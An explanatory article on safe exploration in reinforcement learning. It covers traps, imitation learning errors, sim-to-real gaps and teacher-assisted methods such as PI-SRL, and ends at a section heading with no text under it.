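# Safe exploration in states an agent knows little about

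## The problem of exploring states the agent does not know

Safe exploration is a field of machine learning about agents that must learn by trying things out in settings where a mistake can do serious harm. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its measure of success. The standard examples are robots, aircraft and industrial plants. The field is concerned with harm done during learning, before the agent is good at its task.

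Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the need for safe exploration with a robot helicopter that has just learned an aerobatic manoeuvre by watching an expert pilot. The helicopter has data from only a few flights, so its model of how it will respond to the controls is rough, and the pilot may not have flown the manoeuvre especially well. To improve, the helicopter has to try variations. Some will work better and some will end in a crash, and it cannot always predict which. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it impossible to rule out crashes entirely, so they accept a low probability of crashing.

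Human pilots face the same trade-off. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, report that a human pilot was flying during the first crash in their helicopter project. The pilot was testing the helicopter's limits by moving the sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air. A careful beginner spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, puts it down again, and for a long while stays low enough to land by cutting the power. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, the fuller of their two papers with that title, hoped for algorithms from which such caution would emerge.

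### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* s is the agent's situation, such as the helicopter's position, speed and tilt. An *action* a is something the agent can do in that state, such as setting the control sticks a certain way. *Transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A *reward* r scores each step. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

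Abbeel and Ng remark that the transition probabilities are usually the hardest of these parts to specify. Engineers know what states and actions a helicopter has, and they can normally say what they want it to do. But they need data to learn how it will respond at a given speed and tilt, and a person or a program has to fly it at that speed and tilt to collect the data.

### Why ordinary exploration invites accidents

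The simplest way to gather such data is *epsilon-greedy* exploration. The agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. A controller that acts ten times a second with ε at 0.05 will take a random action every two seconds on average, whatever state it is in. García and Fernández (2015) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that on a helicopter this may cause one crash after another. They add that an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad.

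Optimism about the unknown is a cleverer approach, but it may well be a worse one for a machine that can break. A well-known version is *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). The agent starts with a made-up model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to a fictitious state that keeps giving it. The agent follows the best plan under this model. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that pair as known and replaces the made-up transition with the frequencies it has observed. It needs no separate rule about when to explore, because in pursuing reward it either gets plenty or reaches something unfamiliar and learns from it. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, the agent comes close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

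If the agent's world contains a cliff, stepping over the edge looks as good as anything in that world until the agent has tried it. After the first fall the agent records the true reward, but in its model the step still leads to the fictitious state until the agent has tried it a required number of times. In the proof, that number exceeds (4NT·Rmax / error)³, where N is the number of states and T is the number of steps the agent plans ahead. With ten states, ten steps, rewards up to 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, this is 64 billion trials. This is a worst-case figure that makes the proof work, but even two trials are too many if the first destroys the helicopter.

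Moldovan and Abbeel showed in a small simulation how an agent can get trapped while exploring. Every square of their grid has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent sees only the heights next to squares it has visited. It can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. An R-max explorer, which is designed to seek out unseen squares, went down into places it could not leave. Another explorer first used the heights it already knew to check that it could get back, and it mapped all the ground connected to its starting point. These are toy maps with an unusually simple rule for getting stuck.

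### Traps and ergodicity

A *trap* is a state with no way out, and stepping into one is an irreversible mistake. Most guarantees for exploration algorithms rule out traps by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel write that in such an environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice. A crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift cannot get back up.

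Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge the limitation. They describe a starting state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value, and they point out that nobody can expect a learner without prior knowledge to guess correctly. They therefore score a policy by its value from the worst possible starting state, and say that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. If the environment contains a pit in which every policy earns nothing, the worst-case value of every policy is zero, so an agent stuck in the pit still satisfies the theorem.

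"Ergodic" also has stricter senses. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) cites a textbook definition that constrains the states an agent keeps revisiting under every fixed policy, whereas the reachability sense requires only that some policy can get the agent from any state to any other. The paper also applies the term to rewards, which are ergodic when one agent's average over an endless run equals the average across many agents at a single step. The reachability sense is the basic one for safe exploration because a trap violates it directly.

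Moldovan and Abbeel require that the agent be able to return from the states it explores, rather than assuming that it can. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with probability at least δ. (Most of the literature uses δ for the probability of failure instead.) In one of their examples, the way back from a state goes either up or left, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. A way home exists, but no single plan works in both cases, so going there is unsafe. The same trip would be safe if the agent knew the map. Some of the danger in exploration therefore comes from the agent's ignorance, and more knowledge would remove it without any change in the environment.

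### What initial knowledge leaves open

If an agent cannot learn about traps by falling into them, some of its knowledge has to come from outside. In their survey, García and Fernández say that without outside knowledge, no agent can completely avoid undesirable situations in a high-risk environment. They distinguish three uses of this knowledge.

An agent can use outside knowledge in three ways. The first is to initialise the learning. Examples from a teacher, or experience from a related task, supply the agent's first estimates or its first policy, and exploration then proceeds more or less as usual. The winners of the helicopter event in a 2009 reinforcement-learning competition started an evolutionary search from neural networks that copied error-free teachers, and allowed only slight changes to them. The second is to derive a policy from demonstrations. For example, an agent can build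 a model from recorded flights and work out a policy offline, where nothing can crash. The third is to take advice while exploring. A teacher, who may be a person or a simple controller and need not be an expert, supplies actions either when the agent asks or when the teacher decides to step in.

García and Fernández use *bootstrapping* to mean initialising learning with outside knowledge. The word has other meanings that don't involve a teacher, which can confuse a newcomer. In statistics, it means estimating the properties of a population by repeatedly sampling from the available observations. In temporal-difference learning, a family of reinforcement-learning methods, it means updating one estimate of future reward from another. O'Reilly's *Temporal-Difference Learning, Q-Learning, and n-Step Algorithms* uses the word in both of these senses.

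The survey describes the central problem in its criticism of initialisation. If the initial knowledge does not cover all the important states, the agent may end up with a mediocre policy. As it explores afterwards, it can also reach new states for which it has "no information on how to act", which greatly increases the chance of damage. Demonstrations have the same problem. To do much better than the teacher's examples allow, a learner has to go beyond them, and it will then sooner or later meet a state that nobody demonstrated.

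These difficulties make each other worse. Improving a mediocre policy requires more exploration, which takes the agent to states it knows nothing about. More demonstrations make this happen later and less often. It would stop entirely only if the initial knowledge already covered every state worth visiting, in which case the agent would hardly need to explore. García and Fernández therefore want a further mechanism that operates during exploration, and they suggest teacher advice as one possibility.

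### Unknown does not mean dangerous

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) defines an *error state* as one in which the agent's control ends with damage to itself, to the learning system or to anything outside it. An *unknown state* is one that lies farther than a threshold θ from every state in the agent's memory of past experience. The paper's algorithm, PI-SRL, hands control to a safe baseline policy in unknown states.

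Whether a state is an "error" state depends on harm, while whether it is "unknown" depends on the agent's memory. In García and Fernández's scheme, all the error states are unknown, but so are many harmless states, including some that a better policy would pass through. An agent that treated every unfamiliar state as dangerous would therefore keep to what it already does and never improve. García and Fernández also assume that no known state is an error state. This assumption is only as reliable as the distance measure used to judge whether a state is familiar. Two helicopter states can be numerically close even though the helicopter can still recover in one and is too low to recover in the other.

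*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, described exploration as dangerous because it involves actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. Its authors acknowledged that a hard-coded rule is often enough, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it comes too near the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, so they are unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid. The authors also suspected that exploration that follows a consistent plan over a long period could do more harm than scattered random actions.

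"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is optimistic that even a little prior knowledge can help an agent explore safely. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little information to see which is safer. The paper deals separately with systems that remain confident in situations unlike their training data because they fail to recognise their own ignorance. An exploring agent needs this ability more than most systems do, since it seeks out unfamiliar situations and has to notice when it has found one.

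### Four meanings of "reliable"

A method's reliability depends on what its designers promised, and four promises are common. In the conditions below, c is a cost that measures harm and ξ is the limit on that cost.

| Meaning of "reliable" | Condition |
|---|---|
| No violation ever | P[c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ] = 1 at every step t |
| No violation with probability at least 1 − δ | P[every state in the run is safe] ≥ 1 − δ |
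| Expected cost within a budget | E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ |
| Performance close to a teacher's | expected return of π ≥ expected return of the teacher − α |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the three conditions on harm and several variants. Researchers aim for no violation ever in applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment. Moldovan and Abbeel rejected requiring certain safety as too restrictive for most environments, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. The budget is among the most popular versions, partly because the cost then has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing algorithms carry over.

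Policies that meet the same safety budget can behave very differently. Suppose the budget allows an average of one unsafe step per flight. A policy that takes exactly one unsafe step in every flight meets it, and so does a policy that takes none in 99 flights and a hundred in the next. The probability that a flight includes any unsafe step is 100% under the first policy and 1% under the second.

Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below δ therefore also keeps this probability below δ, but the reverse does not follow. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable budget can imply the probability constraint, but that the two are not equivalent.

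A safety probability also needs to specify the period it covers. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the detour, and it meets a requirement to avoid violations with probability 0.99. But the robot has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 such trips, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The problem comes from judging each trip separately, since the robot's designers know everything in this example.

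Safe exploration also depends on which policies a guarantee covers. A method can produce a final policy that stays within its budget after training on hundreds that did not. Mestres and colleagues observe that the usual methods for constrained learning generally give no guarantee that holds throughout learning. Their own algorithm bounds the violation at every update, but confidence in the bound falls as updates accumulate. If each update has a 0.1% chance of invalidating the bound, the probability that it holds through 500 updates is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. They used the algorithm to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation before running them on the hardware, and they acknowledge that the practical version did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

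Abbeel and Ng guarantee performance close to a teacher's, but make no explicit guarantee about harm. Their agent builds a model from a teacher's demonstrations and tries the policy that looks best in that model. If the policy does clearly worse than the teacher, the agent adds the data from the failed trial and repeats the process. They proved that, given enough demonstrations, this procedure very probably ends within a reasonable number of rounds with a policy whose return is at most α below the teacher's. The agent never explores on purpose. They report that none of the dozens of policies they flew in helicopter tests deliberately jerked the helicopter about as their pilot had done.

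That record is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The guarantee applies only to the final policy, not to the failed flights along the way. It also assumes that every trial can start from a normal state, which is no longer possible once a trial has destroyed the helicopter.

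## Why demonstrations and simulators leave gaps

Abbeel and Ng's agent started from a teacher's demonstrations. Other agents start from estimates of how good each action is, from logged data, or from practice in a simulator. Each of these sources gives an agent a lot of information about some states and little about others.

| Initial knowledge | States it covers | States it misses |
|---|---|---|
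| Copied actions | Those the teacher passed through | Those the agent reaches by copying imperfectly |
| Initial value estimates | Those in the examples behind the estimates | Those where the estimate is an extrapolation |
| Pretraining on stored data | Those in the log, including any recorded mistakes | Those that arise only when the agent departs from the log |
| Practice in a simulator | Any that the simulator can produce, including crashes | Those that depend on physics the simulator leaves out |

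### How small copying errors grow

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, in which the agent learns to predict the teacher's action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the agent's predictions, including its mistakes, affect which states it sees next. In a task such as labelling photographs, a mistake has no effect on the next input.

Suppose someone demonstrates a few laps of a racing game, always driving near the middle of the track. A program copies the steering well but not perfectly, and in one bend it turns slightly too little. It is now to one side of the demonstrated line, where it has few examples, so its next steering command is probably worse and it drifts farther out. Near the edge it has no examples of how to get back, because the person never drove there.

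This is *compounding error*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on it that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the learner's expected total cost over T steps, J(π*) is the teacher's, and no single step costs more than 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner and the teacher choose different actions in a state from the teacher's runs. One factor of T arises because the learner can make a mistake at any of the T steps. The other comes from the steps that remain after a mistake, each of which may cost 1 if the learner never recovers. In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

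### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher first performs the task, and the learner trains on that demonstration. Then the learner performs the task, and the teacher labels every state it visits with the action the teacher would have taken there. The learner adds these labels to its data, retrains on everything, and repeats. Its data then include its own mistakes and how the teacher would recover from them.

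The bound for a policy trained this way, leaving out a constant, is:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the learner's error rate in the states it visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

With an error rate of 0.001 and independent errors, the chance of at least one error in a 1,000-step task is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The quadratic bound on the extra loss is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000, which is uninformative because the loss over 1,000 steps can never exceed 1,000. The linear bound, with u equal to 1, is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The quadratic figure is a worst case. In a simple model where the first mistake is permanent and every step from then on adds a loss of 1, the average loss is about 368, still hundreds of times the linear bound.

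The improvement depends on u being small, meaning the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case u grows in proportion to T, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. Traps cause this worst case. If one wrong action destroys the helicopter on the first step, no teacher can recover in the remaining 999, and the linear bound goes back up to about 1,000.

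DAgger also has to let an unskilled learner take the controls. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, the track floated in space and the kart could fall off at any point. A program trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 data points per round, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. But the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, whereas a real vehicle would have had to survive the falls in the early rounds.

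### The helicopter that crashed with 600,000 examples

García and Fernández ran into the same problem with a simulated helicopter that had to hover in wind. They recorded 100 flights of 6,000 steps each by a safe but mediocre controller and stored every step as a state-action pair, which gave them 600,000 cases. Their copy of the controller found the stored state closest to its current one and repeated the action recorded there, but it crashed continually.

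Twelve numbers described the helicopter's state and the wind varied, so the copy almost never encountered a state exactly like one it had stored. It used the action from the closest stored case, which was therefore slightly wrong each time. These errors accumulated over a flight until the helicopter was far from every stored case, and even the closest one supplied an action meant for a very different situation. More flights by the same controller would mostly have added cases from the region of states where it already stayed. García and Fernández concluded that a perfect copy would need infinitely many cases.

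They then used PI-SRL to build a collection of at most 49,735 cases, about a twelfth as many. Whenever the copy reached an unknown state, the original controller took over, and its action became a new case. The resulting policy hovered without crashing, although it scored somewhat worse than the controller it copied. As in DAgger, the useful examples came from states the learner reached when it strayed.

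García and Fernández describe the 600,000-case test as informal, and a neural network would probably have interpolated between cases better than their nearest-match rule. The result also depended on the task. Storing every demonstration was enough to park a simulated car and to manage a company in a business game, but it usually failed at balancing a pole on a cart.

### From stored data to live learning

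An agent can also begin with *value estimates*, which predict how much reward will follow from each action in each state. A teacher's examples make these estimates reasonably good in the states the teacher visited. Elsewhere the agent extrapolates, and because it prefers actions with high estimates, it tends to choose those it has overestimated. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) warns that during live learning, estimates are typically too high for state-action pairs outside the data, which can mislead the policy. The effect resembles R-max's optimism about the unknown, but it is unintended. The paper's remedy is to keep the agent close to the best policy it has found so far.

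*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed log, with no new actions in the world. To avoid relying on extrapolated values, many methods penalise the policy for departing from the log. The method in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) looks for the policy that maximises

E[Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²]

where Q is the value estimate and a is the action recorded in state s. The first term favours actions that look valuable, and the second favours actions that somebody has actually tried.

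The difficulty comes when the agent starts to learn live, which researchers call *offline-to-online* learning. The penalty in that formula is dropped at this point because it may stop the agent from adapting. But *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) describes how removing such constraints outright makes performance fall, while keeping them slows learning. A temporary fall may be acceptable in a video game, but on a robot it comes just as the agent begins to try new actions on real hardware.

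Algorithms designed for safety have trouble with the transition too. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) took a policy and value estimates trained offline and continued training with a standard safe-learning algorithm. The results were often poor, and training sometimes failed completely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says offline pretraining is attractive because it avoids random exploration at the start, but warns that combining it with online learning is "not a loophole around safety". Once the policy collects new data, it is controlling a live system and has to meet the same safety requirements as any other policy.

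In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the transition safer on a real robot arm by reducing failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken glass or an object pushed out of reach. Before live learning, they used three kinds of demonstration to train a policy for the task, a recovery policy for getting out of near-failures, and a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. During live learning, the model checks each proposed action, and if the predicted risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. On average, this cut such failures by 73.1% and raised performance by 11.3%.

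That is a large reduction, but more than a quarter of the failures remained. The method also needs recordings of failures, which are reasonable to collect when the worst outcome is a broken glass but much less so for a helicopter. Li and colleagues keep the predictor and the recovery policy fixed while the task policy changes, so if the task policy takes the arm into a kind of state missing from the demonstrations, the safeguards have had no more training on it than the task policy has.

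### What a simulator leaves out

In a simulator, an agent can crash thousands of times and learn from every crash, so it can gain experience in states a careful teacher would avoid. But the simulator differs somewhat from the real world, a difference roboticists call the *sim-to-real gap*.

Simulators can omit mundane details. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that learned in simulation to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulator fixed the wheelchair in place, so the robot learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped a real one over. The researchers prevented this by enlarging the chair's simulated outline so that the robot stayed clear of it. The simulator also used an idealised formula for the motors, while the real robot had a controller that nobody had modelled. The differences in force and joint position between the simulation and the real robot grew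 as the joints moved faster.

Even switching simulators can expose a gap. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), researchers trained a small drone in one simulator and then tested it on 100 flights in a more faithful one. The average depth of its worst intrusion into an obstacle's space rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the deepest was 97.1 millimetres. They suggested training with enlarged obstacles to leave a margin. They also flew ten of the test cases on a real drone, with no intrusions. This is encouraging, but so few flights are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as one in four.

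The usual way to narrow the gap is *domain randomisation*. Designers do not know the exact friction, mass or motor strength of the real machine, so they train the agent in many simulators with different values. This widens the range of states and responses it has practised with. But the real world may still fall outside that range, and a policy that is safe on average across the simulators may be unsafe in the real world.

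*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every simulator slightly underestimates the risk. The agent has two actions. In all the simulators, the first leads to a costly state with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. In reality, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The safety budget allows a probability of up to 0.6, and the first action earns more reward. An agent trained in any mixture of these simulators therefore chooses the first action, which exceeds the budget in reality. The same happens with smaller errors, though the agent then exceeds the budget by less.

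Widening the range of simulators does not help if they all leave out the same effect. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simple model of its motion, then tested it in a simulator that added tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. When they widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the car still broke its safety limit. Varying the throttle parameter does not add tyre forces to the simple model.

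### Putting a bound on the simulator's error

If designers can bound how wrong the simulator is, they can leave room for the error. As and colleagues proved that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average simulator error

The simulator error is the distance between the next states the simulators predict and those that would occur in reality, averaged over what the policy does in simulation. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states. The multiplier depends heavily on the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99 and L at 1, the multiplier is 99, so an average error of 0.01 can add 0.99 to the cost.

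Nobody can measure a simulator's true error without data from the real machine, so the SPiDR algorithm uses the variation among several simulators' predictions as a substitute. At each step, it runs simulators with different parameters from the same state and measures the variance of their predictions. It adds this variance, multiplied by a chosen weight λ, to the cost, so the agent learns to avoid states where the predictions vary widely.

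Disagreement among simulators is a reasonable sign of error when the simulators are close to reality, and the proof that this substitute works assumes they are. Simulators that share an omission may agree and all be wrong. For example, if a hundred simulators all treated a wheelchair as fixed to the floor, they would all predict that pushing it is harmless.

SPiDR nevertheless did well in tests. As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran each one five times on a real remote-controlled car or ten times on a four-legged robot. On the legged robot, the cost counted the steps in which any joint came too close to the end of its range. SPiDR's average cost stayed within the budget on both machines. Plain domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but went well over it on both machines. SPiDR also completed every trial on the legged robot without a fall, while a competing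 robust method followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

These are small samples, and the budget limits only the average cost. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it during tests on the real system until the cost comes close to the budget. The first real run is safe only if the designers guessed a large enough starting value.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, and that SPiDR does not test the particular policy on the particular machine. Their method, Dejavu, tests the new policy before it acts. It needs recorded runs from a policy that already runs safely in the real world, and it reweights them so that action sequences the new policy would favour count for more. From these it calculates an upper limit on the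 new policy's expected cost, and it allows the new policy to run only if the limit is within the budget.

A poor simulator cannot invalidate this guarantee, but it produces worse candidates, which need more real data to pass. Dejavu also addresses a problem with the method of Mestres and colleagues, whose guarantee held with less confidence after every update. In its simplest form, Dejavu gives the first test half of the total allowed failure probability, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on. These shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates follow.

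But the test can only use records of what the old policy has done. If the old policy takes some action 10% of the time and the new one takes it 50% of the time, each use of that action multiplies a run's weight by five. Ten uses multiply it by nearly ten million, and a few rare runs then dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore assume a known limit on the weights and suggest training each new policy to stay near the old one. If the old policy never takes an action, its records contain no evidence about what that action does, so Dejavu can certify a series of modest changes but not a sudden move into unknown states.

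### Would larger and more varied data close the gap?

One reply to all this is that the failures come from narrow data and old methods, and that an agent pretrained on enough varied experience would rarely meet anything new. There is theory on its side. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning is better than the quadratic bound suggests. They trained with *log loss*, a standard measure that penalises a model for giving low probability to the action the teacher took. If the teacher is deterministic, one set of parameters serves for every time step, and some policy in the learner's repertoire matches the teacher exactly, the shortfall is at most of the order of

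R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers and n is the number of demonstrations. When each step can earn up to 1, R equals T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task and no longer with its square. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they found that longer tasks did not increase the shortfall once they had adjusted for the larger rewards.

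Robots are a harder case because their actions are usually continuous. A learner can match a choice between "left" and "right" exactly, but it will always be slightly off when it copies a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. For example, an error that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

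The proof uses two machines that a learner cannot tell apart from demonstrations alone. The corrections that stabilise one machine make the other unstable, so a learner that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of the two. It could avoid this by doing nothing, since both machines are stable when left alone, but then it would not be copying the expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing gave larger errors at first but ended up better than every learned policy. If the machine is unstable when left alone, exponential growth in error is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from demonstrations.

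In the same paper, Simchowitz and colleagues also support the optimists by proving that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time, a technique called *action chunking*, also accumulated much less error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both action chunking and the collection of demonstrations that deliberately stray from the expert's path. So the variety of demonstrations matters more than their number, which is consistent with the kart and helicopter examples.

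Collecting that variety on a real helicopter, however, means deliberately flying near its limits, which is how Abbeel and Ng's pilot crashed. A simulator can provide it without that risk, but only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

Current robotics practice suggests that broad pretraining is very useful but leaves something to learn. *Vision-language-action* models learn from large, diverse collections of robot data to turn camera images and instructions into movements. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) describes a growing line of work that improves such models through live trial and error. This evidence concerns performance and doesn't show how many accidents the pretraining prevents. Language models have an advantage here because they learn from far more varied data than any robot and choose between discrete tokens, for which theoretical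 results are more favorable.

The favourable theorems also concern an agent that tries to match its teacher, so they no longer apply once it explores to outperform that teacher.

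## Asking a teacher in unknown states

One way to deal with these gaps is to keep the teacher available during exploration and let it act whenever the agent reaches an unknown state. García and Fernández built PI-SRL on this idea in 2012. Its first stage copies the teacher, as it did with the helicopter controller, and its second stage tries to improve on the copy. Newer methods use neural networks instead of stored examples, but PI-SRL is simple enough that one can see where it stops protecting the agent.

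### How PI-SRL decides when to ask

Besides a state and an action, each case that PI-SRL stores contains an estimate of the return that follows from that state. When the agent reaches a state s, it finds the closest stored state and applies a risk function:

risk(s) = 0 if the closest stored state is less than θ away, and 1 otherwise

The distance is straight-line distance, calculated over all the numbers that describe the state. A risk of 1 means that the state is unknown, not that it is dangerous.

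García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states while the teacher performs the task, which was 0.01 for parking a car and 0.3 for hovering a helicopter. Designers can measure this distance from safe runs by the teacher, before the agent has tried anything. But it reflects how fast the teacher's states change, which may have little to do with how close to a crash the agent can safely go. García and Fernández acknowledge that a wrong value can make the agent treat an unknown state as known, which can lead to damage.

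The first stage starts with no stored cases, so the teacher chooses every action at first. In car parking, the agent was using stored cases to choose almost every action after 40 to 50 trials. The agent then runs the copied policy many times and averages the returns that follow each stored state to get the estimates it needs for the second stage.

The second stage repeats this loop:

1. In a known state, take the stored action plus a random change. The changes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means bolder experiments.
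2. In an unknown state, let the teacher act until the agent is back in a known state.
3. At the end of the episode, discard everything unless the total reward came within 5% of the best so far.
4. After a good enough episode, store the teacher's actions as new cases. Where an altered action did better than expected, put it in place of the stored one.
5. If there are too many cases, delete the ones the agent uses least.

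"Better than expected" means that this quantity is positive:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V is the estimated return from a state, r is the reward for the step, and s′ is the state the agent reaches. Suppose the agent is in a state with an estimated value of 10, tries an altered action, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with an estimated value of 12. With γ at 0.9, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 1.8, so the altered action replaces the stored one.

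García and Fernández describe this rule as risk-seeking because it responds to outcomes that are better than the estimate and ignores those that are worse. A poor action can therefore enter the memory because of a helpful gust of wind. The filter in step 3 also normally excludes episodes that end in a crash, because their scores are too low. The agent then keeps no record of what caused the crash and may do the same thing again.

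### Parking a car

In the parking task, a simulated car has to get around an obstacle and into a garage. The car moves at a constant speed, and the agent only steers. García and Fernández added random noise to the steering, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. They did ten runs of 500 trials at each setting of σ and averaged the results.

| σ | Collisions in 500 trials | Total reward |
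|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No better than the copied policy |
| 0.0009 | 0 | Slightly better |
| 0.09 | 78.8 | 3,053, the highest |
| 0.9 | Many more | Lower |

At the setting with the highest reward, the car hit something in almost one of every six trials. It earned about 6.1 points per trial, compared with 4.75 for the teacher. The settings without collisions barely improved on the teacher.

Much of this comes from the layout of the task, in which better driving meant driving nearer to a collision. The teacher always took the long way round the obstacle. The agent found a shorter version of that route, which passed closer to the obstacle, and later a still shorter route round the other side. García and Fernández concede that PI-SRL will often enter error states while exploring if the known states border directly on them.

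Mistakes are less likely to cause failure when balancing a pole on a cart, because the best policy keeps the pole upright and the cart in the middle of its track, well away from failure. With σ set high, the agent failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000, so its failure rate more than halved as it improved.

García and Fernández also tried the parking task with σ at zero, so that the agent never explored on purpose, and with the steering noise raised from 0.1 to 0.3. The policy that had parked without hitting anything now hit the wall continually. With still more noise, it collided in every episode. An agent can therefore reach unknown states without exploring, because its surroundings have become less predictable.

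The teacher still took over in unknown states during this test, but its help was not enough. The test does not show why. The stored actions may have been wrong for a car that steered so erratically, the teacher may have taken over too late, or the teacher may also have been unable to handle the noise.

### Hovering a helicopter

PI-SRL did better with the simulated helicopter. An episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes, which in this simulator includes drifting more than 20 metres from its target or tilting more than 30 degrees. The reward is a penalty for straying from the target, so scores closer to zero are better. The teacher scored about −78,000 per episode. With σ at 0.0009, PI-SRL averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes and didn't crash in any of ten runs. With σ at 0.009, it averaged about −15,000 but crashed a few times.

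The agent could more than halve the penalty without an accident, but it crashed some helicopters while achieving the rest of the improvement. The program that had won the 2009 helicopter competition scored slightly better than PI-SRL but crashed considerably more often. The winner's crashes all came early in learning, whereas PI-SRL's came later, so the absence of crashes in the first few hundred episodes was little evidence that an agent would avoid them afterward.

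García and Fernández then started the second stage from other collections of cases, with σ at 0.009. When they started from a nearly optimal policy, its performance improved slightly. Starting from a policy that crashed occasionally also led to a nearly optimal one, but with more crashes along the way than starting from a safe policy. A policy that crashed in nearly every episode improved somewhat and then plateaued. With both of the policies that crashed, most of the crashes came early, before the agent had moved away from the states where crashes happen.

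### Why the teacher does not close the gap

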